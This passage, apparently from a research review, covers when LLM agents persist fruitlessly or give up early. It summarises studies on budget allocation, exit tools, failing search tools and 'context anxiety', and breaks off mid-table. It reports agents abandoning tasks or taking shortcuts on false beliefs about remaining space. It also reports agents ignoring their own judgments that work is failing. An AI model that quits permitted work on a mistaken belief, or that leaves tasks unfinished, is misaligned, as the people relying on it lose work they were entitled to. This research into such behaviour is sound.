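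Harder questions received more tokens, but the correlation between difficulty and tokens fell from 0.33 in exams of 5 questions to 0.11 in exams of 20. Fan and colleagues infer that the models respond to difficulty only after starting a question, and don't decide in advance which questions deserve more work. The five smaller open models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest. Telling the models to plan their budget spread the tokens more evenly but did not direct them towards valuable questions. An agent that treated its current question as its only task would behave in roughly this way.

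*R³-Bench* covers larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model received six problems at a time, with a shared budget of 20% or 80% of what it used without a limit. Wang, Ma and colleagues also ran the models on each problem separately at several budgets, and used the results to work out the best way to divide the shared budget. In 72 comparisons across six models, this division beat the model's own choices 71 times and matched them once.

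The models were bound to fall short of the best division, because it relied on results they could not have known in advance. An equal split is a fairer standard. With the larger budget and no tools, it beat the model's own allocation for three of the six models. This comparison still favours the equal split somewhat, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt solved it within a sixth of the budget.

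The reasons for the missed problems are more informative about quitting. Wang, Ma and colleagues examined problems that the best division of the budget would have covered but the model failed to solve. Under the small budget, the most common reason was that the model had used its budget on other problems. Under the larger budget, the model had more often stopped after partial progress. The same models can therefore stay too long with one problem and leave another too soon. The length of the prompt explains little of this. When two models saw all six problems but had to solve only one, their scores fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

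In a test of three models with tools and the small budget, at least one fixed schedule imposed from outside beat the model's own average in six of nine combinations of model and subject. No schedule worked best in every subject, so an operator can't simply replace the agent's judgement with a rule such as "give each problem the same number of actions".

The alternative is harder to see in *AllocBench* (2026) because it is a task that may come later. An agent receives a stream of tasks and can write only a limited number of reusable scripts. If it writes its last script for a task that comes up twice, it may have none left for a task that comes up ten times. The agent has to estimate the value of waiting from the tasks it has seen so far, much as a forager has to learn the average reward rate.

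### Models with a way out

An agent with only one task can still have the alternative of leaving the conversation, if the harness allows it. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, tested three ways of offering this. A model could call a tool, write a particular word, or answer a question about whether it wanted to leave. They usually offered the model a switch to "a new interaction" with the context cleared, and told it truthfully that its choice would not affect the current conversation.

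Three open models continued real conversations that users had held with older chatbots. They chose to leave 0.28% to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. Ensign and colleagues think the true range is more like 0.06% to 7%. Models were more likely to leave when another model had written the earlier replies, which could inflate the rates by up to four times. When one model was asked whether it wanted to leave, 22% of its decisions to leave were mistakes. For example, after several requests to translate or rephrase text, it could treat the question as more text to work on.

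Models left conversations because of abusive users, harmful requests and confusion about who was playing which role. In the case closest to a stuck task, a user correctly pointed out a mistake by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model then left, writing that it could no longer be sure of giving accurate information. This suggests that a low chance of success can prompt a model to leave, although the reason it gave may not be the real cause.

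These results don't show that the models valued the new conversation, because they may only have been avoiding the current one. Ensign and colleagues varied the wording of the exit (for example, "end this chat" and "terminate this instance"), and the rates changed in different directions for different models. But they never varied what the next conversation would contain. To test whether the alternative matters, an experimenter could keep a stuck repair the same and tell the agent that leaving would lead to an easy repair, another stuck repair or no further task. If the agent left equally often in all three cases, the alternative would not be affecting its choice.

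The exit also had no practical benefit, since the conversation continued after the model used it. Qwen2.5-7B didn't always account for this. In one conversation it called the tool 13 times, treated the attempts as failures, and wrote the story the user wanted.

Ensign and colleagues also built a set of 1,630 test prompts from the kinds of situations where models had left conversations. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. Each prompt is a single message, and nearly 90% are requests for something harmful, so these rates are very weak evidence of how often an agent would leave after failing at the same repair a dozen times.

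Instructions can also rule out an exit for an agent with only one task. Claude Opus 4 received a tool for ending conversations in 2025, but it was instructed to use the tool only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the conversation, so a failing test would be unlikely to justify using it.

### Agents with nothing to do

If idle agents do something of their own accord, that activity might be an alternative to the task, as daydreaming is for people. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a memory and a way to message the operator, and told them in the prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted. In each of 18 runs, three per model, the harness called the agent ten times in a row and returned its previous notes each time.

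In seven runs, including all six by GPT-5 and o3, the agents set themselves projects. One o3 agent read about how ants find food, designed a search method based on it, and wrote a program to test the method. It couldn't run the program, but it found four errors by working through the code. In four other runs, the agents experimented on themselves, for example by predicting their own next action. In the remaining seven, they wrote philosophy about their own nature. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in every run.

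So what an agent does without a task depends heavily on the model, and its output isn't necessarily empty or random. In a gap between tasks, one agent may work on a project while another writes an essay.

The agents may have pursued these activities only to follow the prompt, so the activities may not have any value in an agent's choices. Szeider's prompt described the agents as designed for "continuous exploration" and told them to choose something to explore. The harness also called them again after every response, so they couldn't end the run early. Szeider suggests that GPT-5 and o3 have a strong bias from training towards completing tasks, which would explain why they invented tasks.

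The agents also never had to choose between free time and a task. An experimenter could offer that choice by telling an agent stuck on a repair that it may use the rest of its budget however it likes. A second agent would have the same repair and budget, but could only continue or stop. If the first agent abandoned the repair sooner, free time would be a real alternative for it. The two sets of instructions would need almost identical wording, because an agent may take any mention of doing something else as a hint that it should stop.

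## Testing predictions about fruitless persistence

A long series of failures doesn't prove that an agent should have stopped, because an agent with only one task and no other use for its tokens may be right to keep trying. Persistence is fruitless only when the evidence available to the agent favours stopping. Suppose the agent at the failing test has now made forty edits, and the last thirty produced the same error message. If it makes another edit instead of telling the user that the repair has not worked, the remedy depends on why it kept going.

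### Three explanations and their predictions

The agent may continue because another edit has no effort cost or opportunity cost for it, so even a tiny chance of success justifies making one. We call this explanation free effort.

Another possibility is overconfidence. The agent would stop if it correctly estimated the next edit's chance of success at 1%, but it estimates 20%.

The agent may also know that its edits are failing without becoming any more likely to stop. We call this a judgment–action gap. (Past spending might keep an agent going too, but testing for that takes different experiments.)

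A price for each attempt helps to tell these explanations apart. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, give an exact rule for a related decision, which is how many tools to give an agent before it starts. Compared with stopping at once, one more tool is worth adding only if

(V₁ − V₀)/c ≥ λ

Here V₀ is the expected value of the task with the present tools, V₁ is its expected value with one more tool, c is the cost of that tool, and λ is the weight given to each unit of cost. The same rule applies to attempts when each step carries a penalty. Suppose success is worth 1 point and each attempt loses 0.05 points. An agent that correctly estimates its chance of success at 1% should stop. An agent that wrongly estimates it at 20% should continue, but should stop if the penalty rises to 0.25. An agent with a judgment–action gap may ignore both penalties.

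| Change | Free effort | Overconfidence | Judgment–action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt now has a price | Stops when the price exceeds the expected gain | Stops only when the price exceeds its inflated estimate | Continues, or stops regardless of the evidence |
| More attempts fail | Continues while attempts are free | Continues because its estimate stays too high | Recognises the failures but is no more likely to stop |
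| The deadline moves back | Waits for the new deadline | Continues longer only if the old deadline cut it short | May wait for the new deadline out of habit |

Putting a price on further attempts can help show whether an agent persists because effort is free for it or because it fails to act on its own judgment, provided that the experimenter also knows what the agent expects from another attempt. Setting a later deadline can't distinguish these explanations, since the agent may wait in either case.

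### A search tool that fails

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that the researchers could make fail. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question had a knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts. The agent had eight actions, including its final answer, so it could consult the knowledge base at most seven times before answering.

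When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's knowledge base, which was almost always useless. The tool worked throughout some runs and failed throughout others. It could also fail for the first one, two or three results and then recover, or work for two results and then fail. An agent that always stopped using the tool after one bad result would miss the recoveries, while one that never stopped would use its whole budget on a tool that had failed.

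After each result, Zhang and colleagues copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the last result was useful or useless. The question never appeared in the original run, so it couldn't change what the agent did next.

They then needed to test whether these judgments affected stopping. Comparing short series of failures with long ones would be misleading, because a long series also comes later in the run. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action scored +0.50 on such a comparison, although it ignored the evidence.

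Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs at the same step. Their time-matched contrast is the probability of answering when the agent has judged every result useless, minus the probability of answering when it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. For example, after five results, some runs may contain only useless results, while others contain a useful second result and four useless ones. If the agent answers in 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, the contrast is +0.30. The contrast is zero for an agent that decides when to stop based only on the step number.

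### Correct judgments and few stops

Zhang and colleagues tested seven agents: four open models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to search. Wherever the researchers recorded judgments, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most could also recognise a good result. When they first retrieved a paragraph with the necessary facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three of the open models called it useful 77% to 98% of the time, and the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, 57%. Search-R1, however, also called 89% of the working tool's results useless.

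The models rarely answered a question after judging their tool results useless. With a tool that failed throughout, Qwen3-8B judged five results in a row useless on 292 questions and then answered only one of those questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1 of 282, Qwen2.5-7B 3 of 122, and the larger Qwen3-32B 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up its budget on 282 of 284 such questions.

Stopping would have helped, because a model can sometimes answer from memory. Zhang and colleagues replayed the runs of three small models up to the fifth consecutive useless result, then allowed only a final answer.

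| Model | Correct when made to answer | Correct when left to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.1% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 1.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of its 284 questions, or 40%, when the harness made it answer at this point.

The persistence is therefore not justified even if tokens are free. An agent with free searches can reasonably search until its last action, but it should then answer, because a run without an answer earns nothing. The small models instead made about 2.5 more calls on average and failed to give most of the correct answers they could have given.

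One possible defence is that an agent kept searching because it expected to be able to answer later. The basic prompt didn't mention the eight-action budget or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong.

The agents' own estimates partly rebut this defence. Zhang and colleagues asked the three small models, again on a copy of the conversation, how likely they were to be right eventually if they continued and how likely they were to be right if they answered now. An agent that thinks an immediate answer is more likely to be right has no reason to search again, even if searches are free and unlimited. Yet Llama-3.1-8B answered in only 32 of the 595 cases where it gave an immediate answer the higher probability, and Qwen2.5-7B in only 267 of 2,443. This is good evidence of a judgment–action gap in these two models.

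Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing with a failing tool, so overconfidence may explain some of its persistence. But Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering now, and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated it, so overconfidence about further searching can't be the general explanation. The models also gave these estimates in response to an experimenter's question, and may not have made any such estimate while searching.

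### Deadlines and prices

In another condition, Zhang and colleagues told the agents that they had eight actions, that an unanswered question would count as wrong, and that they could answer from memory. A counter showed how many actions remained. Permission to answer from memory alone had little effect on two of the three small models, but stating the budget made all three answer more often. When the tool failed throughout, stating the budget raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 0.7% to 20.3%, and between 51% and 79% of the small models' answers came at the last possible action.

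This result is expected if effort is free, because waiting has no penalty as long as the agent answers in time. It also shows that missing information caused much of the harm in the basic condition.

Zhang and colleagues then doubled the budget to sixteen actions. The small models typically answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, and made roughly twice as many tool calls. When the tool failed throughout, Qwen3-8B made 12.0 calls per question instead of 5.8, and its success rate went from 20.3% to 18.3%. The extra searches brought no improvement, but a model might still make them if it had no effort cost, or if it had a habit of answering when its actions were about to run out.

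The test with a penalty for searching separates these two possibilities better. Its prompt stated that a correct answer earned 1 point and that each search or lookup deducted 0.05. After five useless results, an agent can search twice more before its last action. Those two searches would deduct 0.10 points, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 10 percentage points. An agent that had continued only because searches were free should therefore have stopped sooner in this test.

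The small models hardly reacted. With a failing tool, they still typically answered at the eighth action. Their average score, after subtracting the penalty for calls, differed by only −0.009 to +0.012 from its level with the stated budget alone. Free effort therefore doesn't explain why they waited. Qwen3-8B may have waited because it overestimated what the next search would yield, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B didn't consistently overestimate this.

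The time-matched contrasts tell a similar story.

| Model | Basic prompt | Budget stated | Budget and price stated | Rule enforced by the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.17 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.33 |

An agent can show a negative contrast without ignoring failures, since a useful result gives it something to work with and may lead it to answer sooner. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effect of useful results from that of failures. With the basic prompt, each additional useless judgment lowered the small models' probability of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points.

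The larger models responded more to prompts. When told its budget, Qwen3-32B answered around the sixth action. Telling it the price produced a slightly positive contrast, but this disappeared when Zhang and colleagues compared only runs with the same pattern of failures. Claude Haiku 4.5, told both the budget and the price, answered 98.5% of the questions where its tool was failing, typically at the seventh action. Its average success across all conditions was 66.3%, compared with 51.8% on the same questions when told neither. But a contrast based on when the tool had failed was only +0.01, so its answers did not depend on the evidence. No run gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the budget without the price, so knowing the budget may have produced the whole improvement.

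### A backup tool

The agents may have stayed with the failing tool because leaving it meant giving up on finding evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second search tool that never failed. The prompt described it as slower and more expensive, and recommended it when the ordinary search did not give useful results.

This gave every useless search an opportunity cost, since the agent still had only eight actions.

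By the fourth action, Qwen3-32B had switched tools on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, usually after a single useless result. Qwen2.5-7B had switched tools on 49% and Llama-3.1-8B on only 17%. Llama-3.1-8B answered 5% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% when the ordinary search worked.

When a backup tool was available, the two Qwen3 models acted on a judgment if the prompt named both the evidence and the action to take, so the gap between judgment and action isn't complete. It is less clear that they could weigh accumulating evidence, because one bad result was enough to make them leave. Llama-3.1-8B mostly failed to use the better alternative available to it, which is hard to explain by a lack of effort cost.

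### Instructions and enforcement

If an agent lacks only a good quitting rule, stating one should help. Zhang and colleagues told the agents to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed the rule, with contrasts of +0.09 and +0.08. The other two open models answered early regardless of their judgments.

In a further condition, the agents saw their latest judgment and a running count of useless results, and had to weigh continuing against answering before each action. The three small models still did not stop in response to the count, and their contrasts ranged from −0.24 to −0.14. This result is stronger evidence of a gap between judgment and action than the result from the basic condition, because the agents were shown the relevant facts and had to choose explicitly.

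Finally, the harness applied the rule. After five "useless" judgments in a row, the only action left was to submit an answer. This guarantees the positive contrast in the table's last column, so the result that matters is the change in success rate. The rule raised success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over working, failing and recovering tools. With a tool that failed throughout, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 0% to 38%.

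The improvement depended partly on when the rule fired, since the rule did better than a control that labeled results useless equally often but at random. A simple check for words shared between the question and the result worked about as well as the agents' judgments, so an operator may not need to ask the agent to judge its results.

The rule also removed the dependence on the deadline. With sixteen actions instead of eight, Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models still typically answered at the sixth. (Qwen2.5-7B often answered before the rule could fire.)

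### How far the search results extend

Most of the conditions used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind current commercial agents. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than the others and was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting. It still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule made it answer, and the rule raised its success with a failing tool from 40% to 51%. But it answered only 100 questions, in two conditions, so its response to a price is unknown.

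The rule's threshold also suited the experiment, because in the main conditions a tool that failed four times in a row from the start never recovered. When Zhang and colleagues let tools recover after five failures, enforcing the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41.0% to 19.7%. Five failures are good evidence for leaving a tool only if tools that have failed five times seldom recover.

Unrelated paragraphs are also easy to recognise as useless. When the tool returned paragraphs that were on topic but lacked the necessary facts, the open models called them useless 76% to 97% of the time, less often than with unrelated paragraphs. After judging five results useless, they answered on 2% to 23% of questions. The gap between judging and acting remained, but it was smaller for some models.

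Evidence for a judgment–action gap also comes from frontier models. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) placed obstacles in software repair tasks and recorded 19,371 runs by eight configurations of these models. The agents gathered enough evidence to conclude that they were blocked, but kept working. This is much closer to the example of the agent at the failing test. A monitor in the harness prompted the agent to review its remaining work when the evidence showed a certain pattern, which raised the study's measure of restored task success from 7.6% to 21.8%. The agents could evidently make better use of the evidence when prompted.

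Agents that stopped in time did not always hand the task over well. Requests for help almost always named the obstacle, but 35.7% of the requests only partly described the work already done and checked.

### Optimism about the remaining cost

An agent needs to estimate how much work remains as well as judge the last result. In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues tested such estimates from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The four test environments were a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required searching, software repairs, and a simulated warehouse to manage.

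In this method, a model first carries out a task without being asked for estimates. The experimenters then replay the run up to a certain turn, add a summary of what the model has used so far, and ask the same model how much more it needs to finish. It gives a lower and an upper bound, or answers "impossible" if it judges that it can't finish within the limit. The experimenters repeat this for every turn except the last, so a 12-turn run can provide 11 estimates. For the long software repairs, they used only a sample of turns. They then compare each estimate with what the run went on to use.

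In all 20 combinations of model and environment, wrong estimates were more often too low than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Underestimating cost can make an agent persist fruitlessly, but only if cost affects its decisions. Suppose success is worth 100 points and has a 60% chance, so the expected gain is 60 points, and each thousand tokens has a decision cost of 2 points. If the task needs 40,000 more tokens, the cost is 80 points and the agent should stop. If the agent expects to need only 20,000, it estimates the cost at 40 points and continues. If the decision cost were zero, the agent would continue with either estimate, unless 40,000 tokens exceeded its limit.

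The recognition also seems late partly because we are looking back only at runs that failed. Suppose that, at a certain turn, 100 runs look exactly alike and 70 of them will succeed. The best prediction for each run is "feasible", but a model that predicts this will be wrong about all 30 failures, and will look too optimistic if we examine only those. This selection wouldn't explain why the cost estimates were so consistently low.

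Lin and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run at the first "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The estimates therefore contained useful information before many failed runs ended.

The savings varied greatly between environments. For GPT-5.2 Instant, they were 91% in the warehouse, 20% in software repair and zero in the search task. Lin and colleagues set the warehouse targets and limits so that exactly half the cases were impossible, and an operator should not expect to meet hopeless tasks at that rate. The software repairs are a better guide for coding agents. Savings there ranged from 7% to 51%, and no model raised a false alarm on a successful run.

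The model made its estimates after the run was over, and the experimenters calculated the early stops, so replaying a run doesn't show whether the estimates would have changed what the agent did. While working, the agent may have made no estimate, or it may have made an accurate one and continued anyway, as the search agents often did. Lin and colleagues left estimates during the run to future work because producing them would use tokens. *BAGEN* gives good evidence that the models' estimates are too optimistic, but it can't show that the optimism causes their persistence.

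Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, point to overconfidence as a possible cause. They asked models to decide whether to take on tasks when failure was costly. Every model overestimated its chances of success, but the decisions were roughly rational given those estimates, so the error in that setting lay in the estimates. Several frontier models also became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, likewise found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time.

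These results are compatible with those from the search agents, because accepting a task and leaving one are different decisions. A model deciding whether to accept a task must compare its options, while an agent in the middle of a run can just keep searching. Overconfidence or a judgment–action gap could therefore explain an agent's persistence, and free effort remains a good explanation only if putting a price on effort makes the agent stop.

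Two further studies show persistence that could come from a general tendency to act or from overconfidence. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), models kept reasoning about arithmetic puzzles beyond their ability even when the prompt encouraged them to admit that they didn't know. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 frontier models pairs of similar tasks, one they should carry out and one they should leave alone. On average, their accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on the tasks they should carry out.

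### Diagnosing a persistent agent

The procedure below uses the example of the agent with the failing test, but it works for any agent that an operator can run repeatedly.

1. Check that the agent has a way to stop and knows about it. The harness should accept a report of failure, and the prompt should state the budget and what happens if the run ends without a report. If the agent now stops in good time, it only lacked information.

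2. Check that the persistence is fruitless. Take the run at the fortieth edit, make many copies, and let them continue. If 2% succeed and a repair is worth $100 to the operator, continuing is worth $2 on average. When the further edits cost less than that and delay does no other harm, the operator should let the agent work.

3. Ask for the agent's estimate on a separate copy. It should say whether the last edit brought any progress and how likely it is to succeed from here. Compare the answer with the success rate of the copies that continued.

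4. If the estimate is much too high, correct it. Tell the agent, for example, that only 2 of 100 runs in this position succeeded. An agent that now stops was overconfident. Use a neutral sentence of similar length as a control.

5. If the estimate is about right, state a price for each attempt and leave the budget unchanged. Use one price below the expected gain and one above it. Free effort is the likely explanation if the agent continues at the low price and stops at the high one. The operator can then keep the price in the prompt.

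6. If the agent ignores the price, compare runs at the same turn that contain different amounts of failure, and repeat them with twice the budget. A judgment–action gap is likely if the agent recognises its failures but stops no sooner after many than after few. An answer that always comes just before the deadline points the same way, now that waiting has a price. More information in the prompt will probably not be enough, so the harness should apply the quitting rule. The operator should choose its threshold from past runs, including some in which the agent succeeded after a long series of failures.

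## Testing predictions about giving up early

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes an agent that stopped work too soon because it misjudged how much space was left in its context window. After moving its coding agent, Devin, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cognition found that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that the window was nearly full, even when plenty of space remained. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the evidence can be explained without assuming that the model feels anything.

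Cognition first tried to stop the model from wrapping up early by adding an instruction at the start of the prompt. That wasn't enough, so the company added another at the end. It then found that turning on a context window of 1 million tokens but letting Devin use only 200,000 worked well. If Devin's window had been 200,000 tokens before, the real limit stayed the same and only the apparent limit grew. Cognition gives no figures, and the larger window may have changed other things about how the model ran.

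Anthropic had similar trouble with the same model. Its post on harnesses for long-running work reports that compaction was not enough, and that the harness had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with a written handover. This is a little surprising, because compaction frees space, but perhaps a summary of earlier work still makes a run look long even when most of the window is empty. The problem seems to have faded in later models. According to *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, a blog's summary of the post, it was less severe in Claude Opus 4.5, which could work in one continuous session with compaction.

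### Quitting on a wrong estimate

The quitting rule predicts this kind of mistake. Let N be the number of tokens the rest of a task needs and B the number the agent has left. The agent can finish only if N is no greater than B. But it has to act on its estimates of these numbers, N′ and B′. It is likely to quit early when

N ≤ B but N′ > B′

Suppose a repair needs another 30,000 tokens and the agent has 50,000 left. If the agent believes it has only 20,000 left, it expects to fail. Reporting failure is then the better choice, as long as the report earns some credit or further work has some effort cost. An agent that knows its budget but thinks the repair needs 60,000 tokens will stop for the same reason.

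To test the prediction, an experimenter should vary the budget the agent is told it has, while keeping the real limit too high to interfere. The experimenter can do this without lying by giving one group of agents a budget of 100,000 tokens and another 500,000, telling each group its real budget, and assigning both repairs that need about 30,000. The experimenter then compares how often each group gives up within the first 100,000 tokens. Neither group reaches its cap before then, so if the first group gives up more often, the stated budget must be the cause.

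Perceived cost needs a different change, such as the faster countdown proposed earlier. Doubling the starting figure as well as the rate leaves the agent with the same number of turns, so it has no more reason to fear running out. If it still stops sooner, it is reacting to the apparent cost of a turn. (The experimenter would have to describe the countdown's units as arbitrary, or the faster display would be false.)

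### Six models and the Tower of Hanoi

The largest study of context anxiety uses the Tower of Hanoi puzzle instead of an agent task. The solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks, but the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

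Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, gave six reasoning models 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks, and required them to write out every move. Another model then searched their reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long to write in full. A failure counted as anxiety-driven if the model gave up, citing a lack of room, and as capability-driven if it tried and got the moves wrong.

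| Model | Anxiety-driven share of failures | Accuracy with 8 disks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 29% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 34% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 22% |

The models differed greatly in how often they blamed a lack of room, and the differences had little to do with skill. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave this reason, yet it was the least accurate of the six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rarely gave it, although it was the model that caused Cognition's trouble with Devin. The two results are compatible because the puzzle called for a single answer to a short prompt that mentioned no budget, while Devin's runs could fill much of a context window.

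Igbinedion and colleagues also asked each model how many tokens its answer had used. The models overestimated by about 24% in responses that expressed context anxiety and underestimated by 19% in the others. After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, anxious responses were 15.3 percentage points less likely to be correct. The correct ones were 54% longer. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, anxious responses were again less accurate, but the correct ones were shorter than usual. The extra length may therefore be specific to the Tower of Hanoi.

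### What the token estimates can't explain

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens the solution needs. This is hard to establish because they asked for the estimate after the model had answered, when they showed it the answer and told it to count the tokens. The estimate is therefore the model's count of text in front of it, which may differ from the estimate it would have given before it began. Giving up could even have caused the error, because a model that lists forty moves and then writes that the pattern continues has produced a short answer, and it may count short answers differently from long ones.

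An overestimate of 24% is also too small to explain most of the quitting. If an agent knows its limit, this error changes its decision only when the task needs more than about 81% (1/1.24) of that limit. A Claude model needs about 25 tokens per move by the study's figures, so a puzzle with 10 disks takes roughly 25,600 tokens. Adding 24% gives about 31,700, which is less than half the 64,000 tokens the Claude models could write. A model that gives up here must also believe its limit is much lower or have some other reason to stop, but nobody asked the models what they thought their limit was.

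At 12 disks, however, the Claude models were right to refuse. The solution has 4,095 moves and would take about 102,000 tokens, far above their limit. Other models needed about 53,000 tokens for the moves, and two of them had a limit of 60,000. If reasoning counted towards that limit, those two had fewer than 7,000 tokens left for it. Igbinedion and colleagues describe all the puzzles as well within the models' limits, so they probably counted some sound judgments as anxiety failures.

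The classification also depends on what the models write. A model can write that an answer is too long when it could not have produced the moves at any length. The classification also misses models that give up without writing that they are doing so. Even people found the statements hard to classify. Three annotators labelled 50 pieces of reasoning, and their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the panel of judge models and the annotators' consensus was 0.42. The panel flagged 21% of the cases that the annotators had cleared and missed 20% of those they had flagged.

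The training experiment is a better test because it changes the behaviour instead of only observing it. Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, to imitate reasoning that showed no context anxiety and led to correct solutions. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers.

| Disks | Anxiety before | Anxiety after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
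|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 3.3% | 6.7% |

Training can make a model much less likely to say that an answer is too long, which is good evidence that these statements don't come from a fixed limit on what the model can do. But the model solved hardly any more puzzles. With 30 puzzles at each size, it solved only one more at 7 disks. If answer length had been the main obstacle, roughly halving the statements about it should have come with a far larger gain. It seems that the model usually stopped mentioning length and then failed in another way.

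A control model trained on all the correct solutions, anxious or not, did worse with 5 disks, at 46.7%, which suggests that the choice of examples matters. On the smallest shortest-path grids, which neither model had trained on, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30.0% with the selected examples and to 23.3% with all of them. So most of that gain came from training on correct solutions rather than from removing the anxious ones.

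### Saving context and quitting

An agent that is running out of context can also compact its history and continue. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) studied this at NVIDIA in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*. They gave four models a display of how full the context was and a tool for replacing part of their history with a summary. The tasks were 90 questions about US federal finances, which required searching a large collection of documents, and 22 machine-learning competitions. They set context limits ranging from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, and a warning appeared when the context was nearly full.

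The prompt normally advised the models to consider compacting only when the context was 85% full. Without that advice, several of them compacted long before they needed to. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 first compacted at a median of 29% full instead of about 84%. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 83% to 40% with a limit of 256,000. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the advice but did so regularly without it, at a median of 16% full (about 20,000 tokens) with the 128,000 limit. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less.

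Devoto and colleagues also call early compaction context anxiety, but it differs from quitting because the model continues the task and has more room for it. GPT-6.1 Sol is the clearest example. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it answered 56% of the finance questions when it managed its own context and 21% when the harness did. It also shrank its context more than the other models did, by a median factor of 3.7. Counting compaction as a sign of giving up would therefore rank the most successful agent as the most likely to give up.

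Compacting too early can still lower scores, probably because summaries leave things out. With limits of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the timing advice than when the harness managed their context. Early compaction shows that some models respond to how much space they have used long before it runs out, which earlier evidence couldn't show for the context window. It doesn't show that using space makes them less willing to continue. They may have learned to keep their contexts short because accuracy tends to fall in long ones, or because their training penalized length, as Devoto and colleagues suggest for Kimi.

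Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to quitting when Devoto and colleagues followed four models from their first warning under a 64,000-token limit. The other three mostly compacted, but Opus mostly gave its answer, although it could have compacted and continued. The warning was true, unlike in Cognition's case, where the model ran out of room only by its own estimate. With tight limits, Opus scored lower when it managed its own context than when the harness did. Stopping early may not explain the lower score, because Opus may have had enough evidence to answer in many of these runs. The harness also deleted the oldest events when a request exceeded the limit, which could have lowered the score by itself. Copying the runs at the warning and having half of the copies compact and continue would show how many correct answers Opus lost by stopping.

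### Older counts of abandoned tasks

Reports of agents giving up predate the term "context anxiety". In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorted a sample of failed runs by cause, using GPT-4 to represent older models and o1 to represent newer ones.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned the task too early | 8 | 16 |
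| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other causes | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

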